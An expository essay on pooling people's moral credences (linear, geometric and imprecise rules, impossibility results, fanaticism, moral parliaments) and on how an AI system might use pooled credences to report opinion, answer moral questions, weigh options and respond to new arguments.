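In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich classifies these cases by who learns the evidence and whether the group already has credences about it. In his example of evidence without prior credences, a group hears a radio forecast but has credences only about the weather. He represents such evidence by its likelihood in each world. The table lists the rules under which the group's credences always follow Bayes' rule. The weights may sum to any positive number unless otherwise noted.

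| Who learns the evidence | The group has credences about it | The group has no credences about it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Weighted geometric formula, at least one weight positive | Weighted geometric formula, weights sum to 1 |
| One person | Weighted geometric formula, all weights positive | Multiplicative formula, every weight is 1 |
| Any part of the group | Weighted geometric formula, all weights positive | None |

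The results assume that there is at least one world to which everyone gives some credence. Most also assume that if everyone spreads their credences evenly, the group does too, and that small changes in people's credences never make the group's opinion jump. The bottom right cell is empty because weights can't sum to 1 and also each be 1.

Dietrich observes that the right-hand column matters only because groups lack credences about some of the things they may learn. Groups nearly always have such gaps in ethics, because no questionnaire can cover arguments that nobody has thought of yet. Moral groups also tend to receive both kinds of evidence, since members read the same essays and have separate experiences. Dietrich argues that two people almost never learn exactly the same thing. Anne and Peter may both see a car arrive, but from slightly different angles, and two readers of the sandwich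 case may notice different features of it.

A moral group therefore seems to belong in the empty cell, but the theorem covers only rules whose sole input is people's current credences. Dietrich's earlier formula, which also uses each person's prior, handles both kinds of evidence correctly if the group updates the priors on every public argument.

### Hearing from one person after another

An individual who consults other people one at a time has a similar problem with order. Suppose Leila joins the canteen committee with a credence of 0.4 in A and 0.5 in the claim that testing drugs on monkeys is wrong. She thinks the two are related, and gives 0.3 to both being correct, 0.1 to A alone, 0.2 to the monkey claim alone and 0.4 to neither. Ana reports a credence of 0.8 in A, and Farid reports a credence of 0.6 in the monkey claim. Leila regards both people as her equals.

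Pettigrew and Weisberg study a two-step procedure they call Jeffrey pooling. Leila first merges her credence in A with Ana's. She then adjusts her other credences using a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which does not change her credence in the monkey claim given A or given that A is false. She repeats both steps with Farid's opinion. She does not have to work out how likely Ana was to report 0.8, and the procedure gives the same result as Bayes' rule if Ana's report bears on the monkey claim only through A.

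| Merging method | Claim | After Ana, then Farid | After Farid, then Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Averaging | Testing on monkeys is wrong | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Multiplying odds | A | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Multiplying odds | Testing on monkeys is wrong | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Multiplying works because the order makes no difference. Leila's credences in the four combinations start in the proportions 3, 1, 2 and 4. Ana's opinion multiplies the two in which A is correct by 8 and the other two by 2. Farid's opinion multiplies the two in which the monkey claim is correct by 6 and the other two by 4.

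Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, under four conditions, only this method always gives the same result in either order. When the other person is at 0.5, the merged credence must rise with Leila's own. Two credences of 0.5 must merge into 0.5. Small changes in the two credences must not cause jumps in the merged one, and swapping the two credences must not change the result. This last condition limits the proof to people of equal competence. Pettigrew and Weisberg grant that order sometimes should matter, for instance if a pundit takes offence at being consulted second and starts to rant.

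A result that doesn't depend on the order can still be wrong. Leila double-counts any evidence that Ana and Farid share. And if Ana had said 0.5 after years of study, multiplying would leave Leila's credence unchanged, although a well-informed person's doubt might be a good reason to move it closer to 0.5.

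## What no pooling rule can do at once

Elkin and Pettigrew combine two results about linear pooling into an impossibility theorem. If there are three or more moral worlds, no pooling rule satisfies all of unanimity preservation, eventwise independence, external Bayesianity and non-dictatorship (the requirement that the rule does not always adopt the same person's credences).

1. Unanimity preservation and eventwise independence leave only weighted averages with fixed weights.
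2. A weighted average satisfies external Bayesianity for every profile only if one person has all the weight.
3. That person is a dictator, so the rule violates non-dictatorship.

Dropping any one of the four requirements removes the conflict. Linear pooling violates only external Bayesianity, geometric pooling only eventwise independence, and a dictatorial rule only non-dictatorship. Without unanimity preservation, a rule can make the group certain of one particular moral world whatever its members think. Such a rule is absurd, but it satisfies the other three requirements, because graded evidence never changes a credence of 1. With only two worlds, the four requirements don't conflict. For example, a canteen that asks only whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong (claim A) can satisfy all four by averaging log-odds.

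### Which rule has which property

Unanimity preservation, as defined so far, applies only when people agree on everything. A stronger version requires the group to keep any single credence that all its members share, even if they disagree about the rest. The two versions are equivalent for rules that satisfy eventwise independence. If everyone gives claim A 0.5 but they disagree about claim B, that assisted dying on request is permissible, their opinions on B cannot affect the pooled credence in A, so it must be 0.5, just as if they had agreed on everything. Geometric pooling violates eventwise independence and satisfies only the weaker version. It preserves complete agreement, but in the example with two versions of utilitarianism it turned a shared 0.5 in the duty-based theory into 0.515.

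Elkin and Pettigrew also consider boundedness, the requirement that a pooled credence lie between the lowest and highest individual credences. They defend it by treating members' credences as evidence and by citing research showing that the truth often lies between people's estimates. The case of the two doctors who agree on a dose is a counterexample to boundedness.

The table assumes at least three worlds and at least two people with positive weight.

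| Property | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity on one claim | Yes | No | No |
| Unanimity on everything | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eventwise independence | Yes | No | No |
| Boundedness | Yes | No | No |
| External Bayesianity, facts learned with certainty | No | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity, graded evidence | No | Yes | No |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes |
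| Independence preservation | No | Partly | Partly |
| Non-dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Partly" means that the rule keeps unrelated questions unrelated if the worlds cover no other questions. For multiplicative pooling, the questions must also be unrelated under the shared prior.

### When credences must lie on a grid

Linear pooling no longer belongs in the table if every credence, including the group's, must come from a fixed list, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Bradley and Wagner (2012), in *Realistic Opinion Aggregation*, prove that under this restriction only dictatorial rules satisfy eventwise independence and a minimal unanimity condition, again with three or more worlds.

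The argument starts from the proof for linear pooling, where the pooled credence in a world was a sum of contributions, one from each person. If everyone gives a world 1, the group gives it 1, so if everyone gives it 0.1, the group must give it 0.1. Each person's contribution to this 0.1 is the credence the group would have if that person gave the world 0.1 and everyone else gave it 0, so it must also be on the list. The list has nothing between 0 and 0.1, so one person contributes the whole 0.1. The same person then contributes 0.2 when she gives a world 0.2, and so on up to 1, which makes her a dictator. The argument also covers yes-or-no judgements, where the list contains only 0 and 1.

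Rounding the averages to one decimal place doesn't help, because the results may not add up to 1. Suppose one person gives three theories credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The averages are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Rounding halves up gives a total of 1.1, and rounding them down gives 0.9. The organisers could round one of the first two averages up and the other down, but then they would be deciding which theory to favour.

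The theorem does not apply to most surveys with fixed answer scales, because the respondents' answers have to be on the scale but the pooled credence doesn't. If Ana answers 0.8 and Farid 0.5, the organisers can report 0.65. The theorem does apply if a committee must choose one of the questionnaire's labels, such as "rather likely", as its answer, or if members have to adopt the group's credence as their own and may state credences only in tenths. For a single yes-or-no question, an odd-numbered group can use the median, which is always on the scale. With three options, the medians may not add up to 1. For example, if three people each give 0.6 to a different theory and 0.2 to the other two, all three medians are 0.2, so they add up to only 0.6.

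Wagner remarks in a preprint that the set of permitted values is always finite in practice, which is true because any printed or stored number has a limited number of digits. But rounding a group's average to the nearest hundredth changes it by at most 0.005, whereas rounding it to a five-point scale from 0 to 1 can change it by 0.125, which is enough to matter.

### Asking less of the rule

One way to avoid the main impossibility is to require eventwise independence only for some claims. Suppose everyone treats A and B as unrelated, and the canteen wants its credence in each to depend only on people's credences in that claim, but doesn't require this for "A and B". It can average the log-odds on A, do the same for B, and multiply the resulting credences. This satisfies the restricted requirement and preserves unanimity, and shared evidence about either claim has the same effect before and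 after pooling. The method fails when someone starts to think that A and B are connected, or when an argument bears on both. Dietrich and List's premise-based approach also restricts the requirement, but its conditions on the premises imply linear pooling, so the order of pooling and updating still matters.

A group can also drop a requirement that its purpose does not need. For example, a survey that only reports opinion can drop external Bayesianity. Unanimity preservation is a poor requirement for people with separate evidence because, as Elkin and Pettigrew note, each person's evidence may strongly support a claim that the combined evidence refutes.

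A group can sometimes give up even non-dictatorship. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an intelligence organisation whose head reads every report while each officer reads only some. If they all started from the same prior, the group can adopt the head's credences. This reasoning is harder to apply to an ethics committee whose chair heard every patient's testimony, because her colleagues probably did not start with her moral credences and may doubt her interpretation of what she heard.

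### Returning a set of credences

The theorem assumes that the group must end with one set of credences. Imprecise pooling drops this assumption and returns many sets. The convex version returns every weighted average of the respondents' credences. A simpler version returns only the respondents' own credences. Ana's credence in claim A is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, so the convex version gives every number from 0.2 to 0.8, while the simpler version gives only 0.2 and 0.8.

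Each member of the set assigns a credence to each of the four worlds. If Ana's weight is w, the credences in A and B are both 0.2 + 0.6w. Each credence therefore ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, but no member of the set gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. A report that lists only the ranges omits this fact.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, follow the philosopher Isaac Levi in defending the convex version as an account of consensus. People who want to investigate a question together can begin by keeping what they agree on and suspending judgement about the rest. Ana and Ben agree that the credence in A should be at least 0.2 and at most 0.8. A pooled credence of 0.5 goes beyond this agreement without being the result of inquiry, so on Levi's view it is at best a compromise.

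Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that convex pooling satisfies suitably extended versions of unanimity preservation, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity. It is also non-dictatorial whenever people disagree, because the set contains everyone's opinion. External Bayesianity is the surprising property, since linear pooling violates it. By Raiffa's theorem, updating a weighted average of credences produces an average of the updated credences with different weights. The convex set contains the averages for all weights, so the change in weights doesn't change the set. After the thirty people's verdict on the leftover chicken sandwich, which divided the odds on A by 4, the set runs from 0.06 to 0.50 whether Ana and Ben update before or after pooling.

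The convex version fails independence preservation because its set contains the equal-weights average, which makes A and B dependent. The simpler version passes because its set contains only Ana's and Ben's own credences. The convex version does satisfy a weaker condition, under which learning one of two unrelated claims must not change the set of credences in the other. If the group becomes certain of B, the equal-weights credence in A rises from 0.5 to 0.68, but the set of credences in A still runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

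Only the simpler version has every property on Elkin and Pettigrew's list, but the list leaves out individualwise Bayesianity, which neither version satisfies. If only Ana hears of the verdict, the credences in A range from 0.2 to 0.5, but if the whole group hears of it after pooling, they range from 0.06 to 0.5. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this a merit of convex pooling, since what one person has learned is not yet common ground. Their view is reasonable for a group looking for a neutral starting point, but not for one that wants to use everything its members know.

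### The argument from regret

In *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, Elkin (2021) argues for imprecise pooling by considering the bets a group would make. Suppose the group trades tickets that pay £1 if claim A is correct. If the group buys a ticket for u pounds, a member with credence p in A regrets the purchase by u − p if u is greater than p. If the group sells a ticket for u pounds, she regrets the sale by p − u if p is greater than u. The regret is about the price, so she can feel it without ever learning whether A is correct. Elkin's No Regrets criterion requires that no member regret buying at the highest price the group would pay or selling at the lowest price it would accept.

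With a pooled credence of 0.5, the group buys and sells at 50p. Ben thinks it has overpaid by 30p, and Ana thinks it has sold for 30p too little. At any price between 20p and 80p, the two regrets add up to 60p, so changing the price only shifts regret from one member to the other. Linear pooling avoids all regret about buying only if the price is 20p, which makes Ben the dictator and raises Ana's regret about selling to 60p. An imprecise group buys for at most its lowest credence, 20p, and sells for at least its highest, 80p, so neither member regrets a trade. Elkin proves this for the convex version. The simpler version also passes, because it has the same lowest and highest credences as the convex one.

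Elkin also cites a 2007 experiment by Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian as empirical support for imprecise pooling. People offered less for a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of balls when they decided in pairs than when they decided alone, and pairs had a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. This suggests that groups combine opinions somewhat as imprecise pooling does, but not that they should.

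The criterion counts the trades a member dislikes but not the missed trades she would have liked. If someone offers the group the ticket for 45p, the imprecise group declines, and Ana thinks it has missed an expected gain of 35p. The argument is strongest where a group is accountable to every member for its bad deals and can refuse a deal without losing anything. Groups making moral decisions can rarely refuse so freely. For example, a canteen that can't decide whether to serve chicken still has to serve lunch.

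### What a range leaves undecided

The canteen can't decide what to serve based only on Ana and Ben's range of 0.2 to 0.8. In the earlier example, factory-farmed chicken had a choiceworthiness of −10 if A is correct and 0 if it isn't, lentils had 0 if A is correct and −10 if it isn't, and free-range chicken had −3 either way. Factory-farmed chicken has the highest expected choiceworthiness if the credence in A is below 0.3, free-range chicken if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and lentils if it is above 0.7.

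Levi's decision rule permits any option that is best according to at least one member of the set. With the convex set, which includes every average of Ana's and Ben's credences, the rule permits all three meals. With only their own credences, it permits lentils and factory-farmed chicken but rules out free-range chicken, the obvious compromise and the only meal that neither of them thinks terrible. Levi includes the averages because they are possible resolutions of the conflict. But including every average can also be wrong. In Elkin's example, a group that learns that a coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.6 or exactly 0.7 has no reason to include the numbers in between.

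A more cautious rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, picks the option whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. Here it picks free-range chicken, whose lowest value is −3, compared with −8 for each of the other two. The rule gives the same answer for both versions of the set, because the lowest value always occurs at one of the respondents' own credences. But it lets the most extreme respondent decide. Among the hundred people asked whether killing insects for convenience is gravely wrong, ninety-five had a credence of 0.001 and five had 0.9, so the range is 0.001 to 0.9, as it would be if only one person had said 0.9. When the group considers an option that kills insects, the cautious rule evaluates it at 0.9.

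Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge that an expert can exploit imprecise pooling by submitting a credence close to 0 or 1, and that there is no agreed system of weights to prevent this. The organisers could leave out the most extreme answers, but then they would again have to decide whose opinions count. In a survey of a thousand people, the range for any contested moral claim will probably run from near 0 to near 1.

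Adding respondents can only widen the range or leave it unchanged. Stewart and Ojea Quintana take this objection from Robert Nau and reply that larger groups have less common ground, and that inquiry, rather than pooling, should reduce disagreement. The sandwich verdict did narrow the range, from a width of 0.6 to 0.44, because Ana and Ben agreed on its force. When they disagreed about the force of two arguments, the pooled credence stayed at 0.5, but the range widened to between 0.06 and 0.94, so the range at least shows that their credences moved further apart.

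Even evidence that everyone interprets the same way can widen the range of a group's credences, an effect called dilation. Suppose Ana and Ben both give A 0.5, while Ana gives B 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2, and both treat the claims as independent. A proof that A and B are either both true or both false would move Ana's credence in A to 0.8 and Ben's to 0.2. A proof that exactly one is true would move Ana's to 0.2 and Ben's to 0.8. Either way, a group that agreed on 0.5 for A would then range from 0.2 to 0.8.

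Imprecise pooling is more useful as a check on a precise pool than as a replacement for it. Elkin and Pettigrew recommend the convex version for testing whether a conclusion holds under every choice of weights. If free-range chicken had a choiceworthiness of −1 instead of −3, it would be the best option at every credence from 0.2 to 0.8, and Ana and Ben could order it without agreeing on how much weight each of them should get.

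## Choosing a rule for an AI system

An AI system could use a pooled moral credence to report how people's opinions are spread, answer a moral question, weigh options when moral theories disagree, or respond to a new argument in conversation. Each use needs a different property from the pooling rule, and no rule has them all, so a system that uses one rule for everything will get some answers wrong.

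*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of aggregation that a machine may need. Value aggregation combines the considerations for and against an option. Uncertainty aggregation combines verdicts across the situations the machine may be in and the moral theories that may be right, weighted by their probabilities. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people. The paper's example is a moderation system deciding whether to remove the Vietnam War photograph "Napalm Girl". Weighing the child's dignity against the historical record is value aggregation, weighing theories that disagree about the importance of dignity is uncertainty aggregation, and polling people about the removal is social aggregation.

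Pooling moral credences is a form of social aggregation, and its result can then be used in an uncertainty aggregation. Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers who use social aggregation to avoid moral theory only move the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. Someone still has to decide who gets a say, how to measure opinions and how to combine them.

### Reporting the spread of opinion

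Suppose a user asks what people think about killing insects for convenience, and the system has the credences of the hundred people from the earlier example. Ninety-five gave 0.001 to the claim that it is gravely wrong, and five gave 0.9. The most important requirement for a report is that the figure for a claim depends only on what people said about that claim. Linear pooling with equal weights guarantees this and gives 0.046, the average answer. Geometric pooling gives 0.0016, but that figure could change if the survey had also asked about something else.

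The average is still a poor summary by itself, because it would also be 0.046 if all hundred people had given 0.046. The system should first report that ninety-five people thought it almost certainly false that killing insects is gravely wrong, while five thought it very likely true.

When the goal is to describe a group's moral views, the false correlations of linear pooling are harmless. If the pool links a claim about factory farming to one about assisted dying, it correctly describes a group in which people who accept one tend to accept the other. But the link is not a reason to change one's mind about factory farming after reading an essay on assisted dying.

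Reporting moral opinions can also change them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who saw how others had judged a dilemma were more likely to change their verdict or lose confidence. If an AI system tells millions of users how opinion is split and its developer surveys some of them a year later, their answers will partly reflect the earlier report. The developer should at least ask respondents whether they have seen the earlier figures.

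### Answering a moral question

A user who asks whether killing insects for convenience is gravely wrong wants an estimate of the truth, so the most important question is how much separate evidence the respondents have. The system can be too confident if it counts one widely read argument a hundred times, or too cautious if it averages away evidence that different people found independently. Supra-Bayesian pooling is the only approach that makes assumptions about shared evidence explicit, but it rarely yields a single figure. The correlated log-odds model gave a credence of 0.69 or 0.98 for the same survey, depending on the assumed correlation between people's errors.

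A further reason for caution is that a language model learned about ethics from text by people like the survey respondents, so it counts many of the same arguments twice if it treats a survey as fresh evidence. It will usually do better to explain the main arguments, give a range of credences, and say which assumptions produce each end.

A developer might also train one model on the opinions of each of several groups and then combine the models. Most neural networks that produce text score every possible next word or piece of a word and convert the scores into probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* points out that adding these scores from several components amounts to geometric pooling. A developer who combined the models this way would be pooling geometrically over words, whether or not she intended to, and synonyms would cause the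 same trouble as rival versions of utilitarianism. Suppose that, for some act, one model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7, "immoral" 0.01 and "fine" 0.29, while the other reverses the first two numbers. Each model gives "wrong" and "immoral" a combined probability of 0.71, but the equal-weights geometric pool gives "fine" a probability of 0.63.

The same paper proves some results that seem to favour geometric pooling. In its theory, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, which is meant to express both what the agent expects and what it wants. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. It benefits from joining a group if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own. With linear pooling, no agent can benefit unless another loses. The same is true of geometric pooling when two agents disagree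 about two outcomes, but with three or more outcomes every member of a group can benefit.

For example, two agents both give the first of three outcomes a probability of 0.9. The first agent gives the remaining outcomes 0.07 and 0.03, and the second gives them 0.03 and 0.07. Each agent has an expected welfare of −0.386 under its own probabilities. The geometric pool gives the three outcomes 0.908, 0.046 and 0.046, which raises both agents' expected welfare to −0.381. The linear pool leaves the first outcome at 0.9 and lowers both agents' expected welfare to −0.403.

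Both agents benefit because the pool makes the outcome they favour more probable. If the three outcomes were moral theories, the pool would have raised the group's credence in one theory merely because people disagreed about the other two, as it did when a shared 0.5 became 0.515. Respondents have no reason to welcome that, since people who give 0.9 to the claim that eating meat is wrong may well wish it were false. The theorems therefore offer very little guidance on how to pool people's moral credences. They may help describe how tendencies inside a network fit together, although the paper does not claim to have identified such tendencies in any trained model.

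### Weighing options when theories disagree

The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the sum, over all moral theories, of the credence in the theory times the option's choiceworthiness according to it. The method requires a common scale, so that one can say how a wrong on one theory compares with a benefit on another. Suppose that killing some insects is 100 units wrong if the minority's theory is correct and 1 unit right otherwise, and that leaving them alone has a choiceworthiness of 0 either way. If p is the credence in the minority's theory, killing them has an expected choiceworthiness of

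(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p.

The act is therefore allowed only if p is below 1/101, or about 0.0099. For each credence, the last column of the table shows how many units wrong the act would have to be, on the minority's theory, to be disallowed.

| Source of the credence | Credence | Expected choiceworthiness | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a credence above 0.5 | 0.05 | −4.05 | 19 |
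| Linear pool | 0.046 | −3.64 | 21 |
| Geometric pool | 0.0016 | 0.84 | 634 |
| Median respondent | 0.001 | 0.90 | 999 |

The linear pool forbids the act and the geometric pool allows it. Ninety-five of the hundred people would allow it by their own credences. The linear pool would still just barely forbid it if one person had a credence of 0.9 and the other ninety-nine had credences of 0.001.

Many philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with very low credence determines what to do because it assigns enormous stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) illustrates this with a small firefighting robot that can save only one of two burning rooms. The right room holds a collapsed person, and there is an even chance that the left room holds four people. Utilitarianism assigns −1 to entering the left room and −2 to entering the right. A theory with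 a strict duty to save anyone in immediate danger assigns them −10,000 and −1,000. With credences of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in the other theory, the expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so a robot that maximizes expected choiceworthiness enters the right room.

Szabo and colleagues call a method k-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking of the options. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k, however small. One of their alternatives, the trimmed mean, drops the theories that give an option its highest and lowest scores, up to a credence of k at each end, before averaging. It resists control by theories whose total credence is k or less. The other ranks options by their weighted median score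 and is never fanatical, but a theory with a credence above 0.5 always determines the ranking, no matter how much is at stake according to the others.

With the linear pool and a k of 0.1, trimming removes the minority's theory, and killing the insects is allowed. With a k of 0.04, the theory's credence of 0.046 is too large to drop, and killing them is forbidden. But if somebody divides the theory into ten equally likely versions that agree about insects, trimming drops eight of them, and killing the insects is allowed again. A developer could avoid this by always dropping exactly k from each end, even if that means dropping part of a theory.

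Geometric pooling only raises the tipping point for fanaticism, from 21 units to 634. Its result also depends on how many decimal places the answers use, since the act would have been forbidden if the ninety-five had answered 0.01. With linear pooling, if people agree on how right or wrong each option is in each moral world, an option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of what the individuals expect, so an option that everyone expects to be better than another stays better in the pool. Geometric pooling does not guarantee this, which is how the hospital came to run a trial on monkeys that both Clara and David opposed. A developer should therefore pool linearly. If she wants to limit the influence of high stakes, she should use a separate rule that others can see and criticise.

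### Small minorities and small doubts

"Low credence" can mean two things in these papers. Szabo and colleagues give their robot a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism because the vast majority of the people the robot serves support the theory. A credence of 0.01 would then mean that very few people support a theory, and letting that theory determine the robot's behaviour looks undemocratic. But a credence of 0.01 could also mean that everyone sees a 1 per cent chance that an act is terrible. Avoiding the act is then ordinary caution, like wearing a seat belt.

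The linear pool gives 0.046 both when a hundred people all have a credence of 0.046 and when five have 0.9 and ninety-five have 0.001. The geometric pool gives 0.046 in the first case and 0.0016 in the second. This difference is probably the best argument for using the geometric pool to make decisions. However, a system that has the individual answers can check whether the doubt is widespread and still keep the guarantee that linear pooling provides.

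*Accounting for Context*, by two of the same researchers, also treats the share of a population that supports a theory as the credence in it. This is a mistake if the aim is to represent how confident people are. In an earlier example, the share was 0.6 and the average credence was 0.35. An act with a choiceworthiness of −1 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false would have an expected choiceworthiness of −0.2 using the share and 0.3 using the average. The share might measure political support, but then the result is closer to a weighted vote than to a decision under moral uncertainty.

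That paper's main proposal is to adjust the credences separately for each option. In one example, the robot must choose between a room on the left with scarce insulin and a room on the right with an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules and calculates only when no rule applies, scores them 4 and 3. The starting credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences reliably, so both theories are equally unreliable about the left room, and their credences stay the same. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism can rely on a rule about saving lives, so its credence rises to 0.87. The left room's total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right room's is 0.87 ×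 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right, although both theories prefer the left.

This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another if every theory does. The paper proves that any method of ranking that responds to the credences in a certain way can violate the principle if the context can change the credences without limit. It compares the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses when the groups are combined. In the best-known example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men at a higher rate overall, although most of its largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. On this view, the robot's choice is surprising but not necessarily wrong.

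The comparison is not convincing, because the Berkeley totals depend on how many people really applied to each department, while the robot's totals depend on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores keeps the difference between them the same, and would not affect the ranking if the credences were the same for both options. But here the left room then scores 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. The right room won only because more weight went to the theory that uses larger numbers. Uncertainty about consequences is a reason to revise the estimate of how many people the insulin will save, not to believe less in utilitarianism for one room than for the other.

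### Parliaments and compromises

Newberry and Ord avoid multiplying credences by stakes. In their parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. If each of the hundred people divides 1,000 delegates among the theories according to her credences, the minority's theory gets 4,595 of the 100,000 seats, the same share as under linear pooling. Geometric pooling would give it about 158, too small a share for even one seat in a parliament of 100.

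The delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning would equal its share of the vote, which gives a large party a reason to bargain with a small one. But the option with the most votes wins, so the parliament doesn't pick an unpopular option by chance. A theory doesn't gain seats by rating the stakes as enormous. The insects' delegates can't stop the act by themselves, but they can offer their votes on other matters in exchange for stopping it. The others gain only 1 unit from the act, so they shouldn't need much in return.

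Delegates in a parliament need an agenda on which they can trade, so the parliament's designers must choose how many decisions it covers. If the parliament takes decisions separately, it may choose a series of options that is worse by every theory's standards than some other series. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that it may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Considering all decisions in one session would avoid these problems, but nobody could work out the result. This difficulty is especially serious for an AI system that makes millions of small choices for different people. Newberry and Ord also cite Nick Beckstead's proof that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach must be reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid, or cyclic in its preferences.

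Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage of the parliament that it finds compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness would miss. In the canteen example, with a credence of 0.5 in each theory, lentils and factory-farmed chicken both have an expected choiceworthiness of −5. Free-range chicken is therefore the best choice if it scores −3 on both theories, but not if it scores −6. A parliament might still choose it at −6, but tossing a coin between lentils and factory-farmed chicken would then have a higher expected score on both theories, so the compromise is not obviously an improvement.

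Ordinary people seem to like compromises. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared people's choices with two methods, adding up the benefits and multiplying them, which is known as the Nash product. In one scenario, three equally large groups would save $51, $1 and $1 on a medical visit under the first proposal, $1, $101 and $101 under the second, and $51 each under the third. The second has the largest sum, and the third has the largest product. When the two methods disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, between 67 and 76 per cent matched the product. The charts mattered because people found the raw numbers hard. Without a chart, only 56 of 132 answers picked the best proposal even when both methods recommended the same one.

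The choices of GPT-4, the most capable language model in the study, favoured the product even more strongly. But without a verbal description equivalent to the chart, it often failed to choose the proposal that was best under both methods. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

The study supports compromise when a system divides known benefits among groups of people. It doesn't support geometric pooling of credences, even though both methods use multiplication. Participants were not uncertain about which moral theory was right, and the groups' gains had a natural zero point. Moore and colleagues also had to restrict the gains to at least 1, because the product gives poor results below that. The calculation therefore can't include an act that is 100 units wrong on one theory.

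### Responding to a new argument

When a user offers a new argument, the most important property of a pooling rule is external Bayesianity, which means that pooling and updating give the same result in either order. Suppose a user's argument about insect pain should multiply the odds on the minority's claim by 10, and all hundred people would agree on this. If they updated their own credences, the linear pool would rise from 0.046 to 0.059. If the system stored only the pooled figure and updated that, it would rise to 0.33. Updating the pooled figure would in effect increase the five people's combined weight from 0.05 to 0.32, because they found the argument less surprising than the others did. The geometric pool rises from 0.0016 to 0.016 in either order, which is enough to forbid killing the insects.

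A system that keeps only a pooled figure should therefore pool geometrically, over a list of moral worlds that does not change during the conversation. A system that keeps every respondent's credences can update them individually and then pool them linearly. This is better because the system can use the same data to report opinion and to weigh options, without giving both 0.046 and 0.0016 as its credence in one claim.

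Neither arrangement prevents double counting. If the respondents had already considered the argument, their credences reflect it, and the system should not update on it at all. If a user repeats the argument in five differently worded messages, the system should update at most once. The developer therefore needs a record of the arguments the respondents had heard before they answered, and the system has to recognise paraphrases of the same argument.

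It is also unclear who should judge an argument's strength. If the system decides that an argument multiplies the odds by 10, the result partly reflects the system's own moral judgement. The developer could instead show new arguments to a sample of respondents, record the factor by which each person's odds change, and use the geometric mean. Until the developer has done this, an argument can affect what the system says in the conversation where it is raised, but it should not change the stored credences that all other users rely on.

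### What developers have published

It is unclear whether any developer uses pooled moral credences in a product, since the methods above come from research papers, not companies' documentation. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models describe a different approach. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) reports that the company published them on 21 January 2026 as an 84-page constitution written mainly for Claude itself. Anthropic wants Claude to show good judgement in real decisions, including under moral uncertainty and disagreement. In the version that rickmossart quotes in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, Claude should try to have calibrated uncertainty about ethical positions and not adopt a fixed framework. A commentary in Lawfare reports that the constitution prescribes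 professional reticence on contested political and social questions. The commentator also objects that it leaves Claude to weigh competing values largely unaided, and that those values are typical of rich Western democracies.

These passages are about Claude's own judgement and include no survey of people's credences and no pooling rule. They don't show what OpenAI, Google or other developers do. A pooled credence could help a model that aims for calibrated uncertainty, but nobody can test calibration on moral claims directly. It could also answer part of Lawfare's criticism, since a survey shows whose opinions the developer has counted. But the developer would still choose the sample and the weights, as Baum and Slavkovik would point out.

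### A checklist for a proposed procedure

1. Which of the four uses is the pooled credence for, and does the system tell users whether it is a summary, a compromise or an estimate of the truth?
2. Did respondents state credences, or did someone convert votes, ratings or shares of supporters into credences?
3. Whom did the organisers ask, who chose the weights, and can outsiders see and challenge both?
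4. Does the result change much if answers of 0.001 become 0.01, or if the floor for answers of 0 changes?
5. Does it change if someone splits one theory into several versions or adds a question on another topic?
6. Do claims that respondents consider unrelated stay unrelated in the pool? If not, can anyone name a principle that connects them?
7. Does a new argument have the same effect before and after pooling, and what stops the system from counting it twice?
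8. How many respondents would have to change their answers to reverse a decision, and how high would the stakes have to be?
9. Does the procedure ever choose an option that every respondent, or every theory, ranks below another available option?
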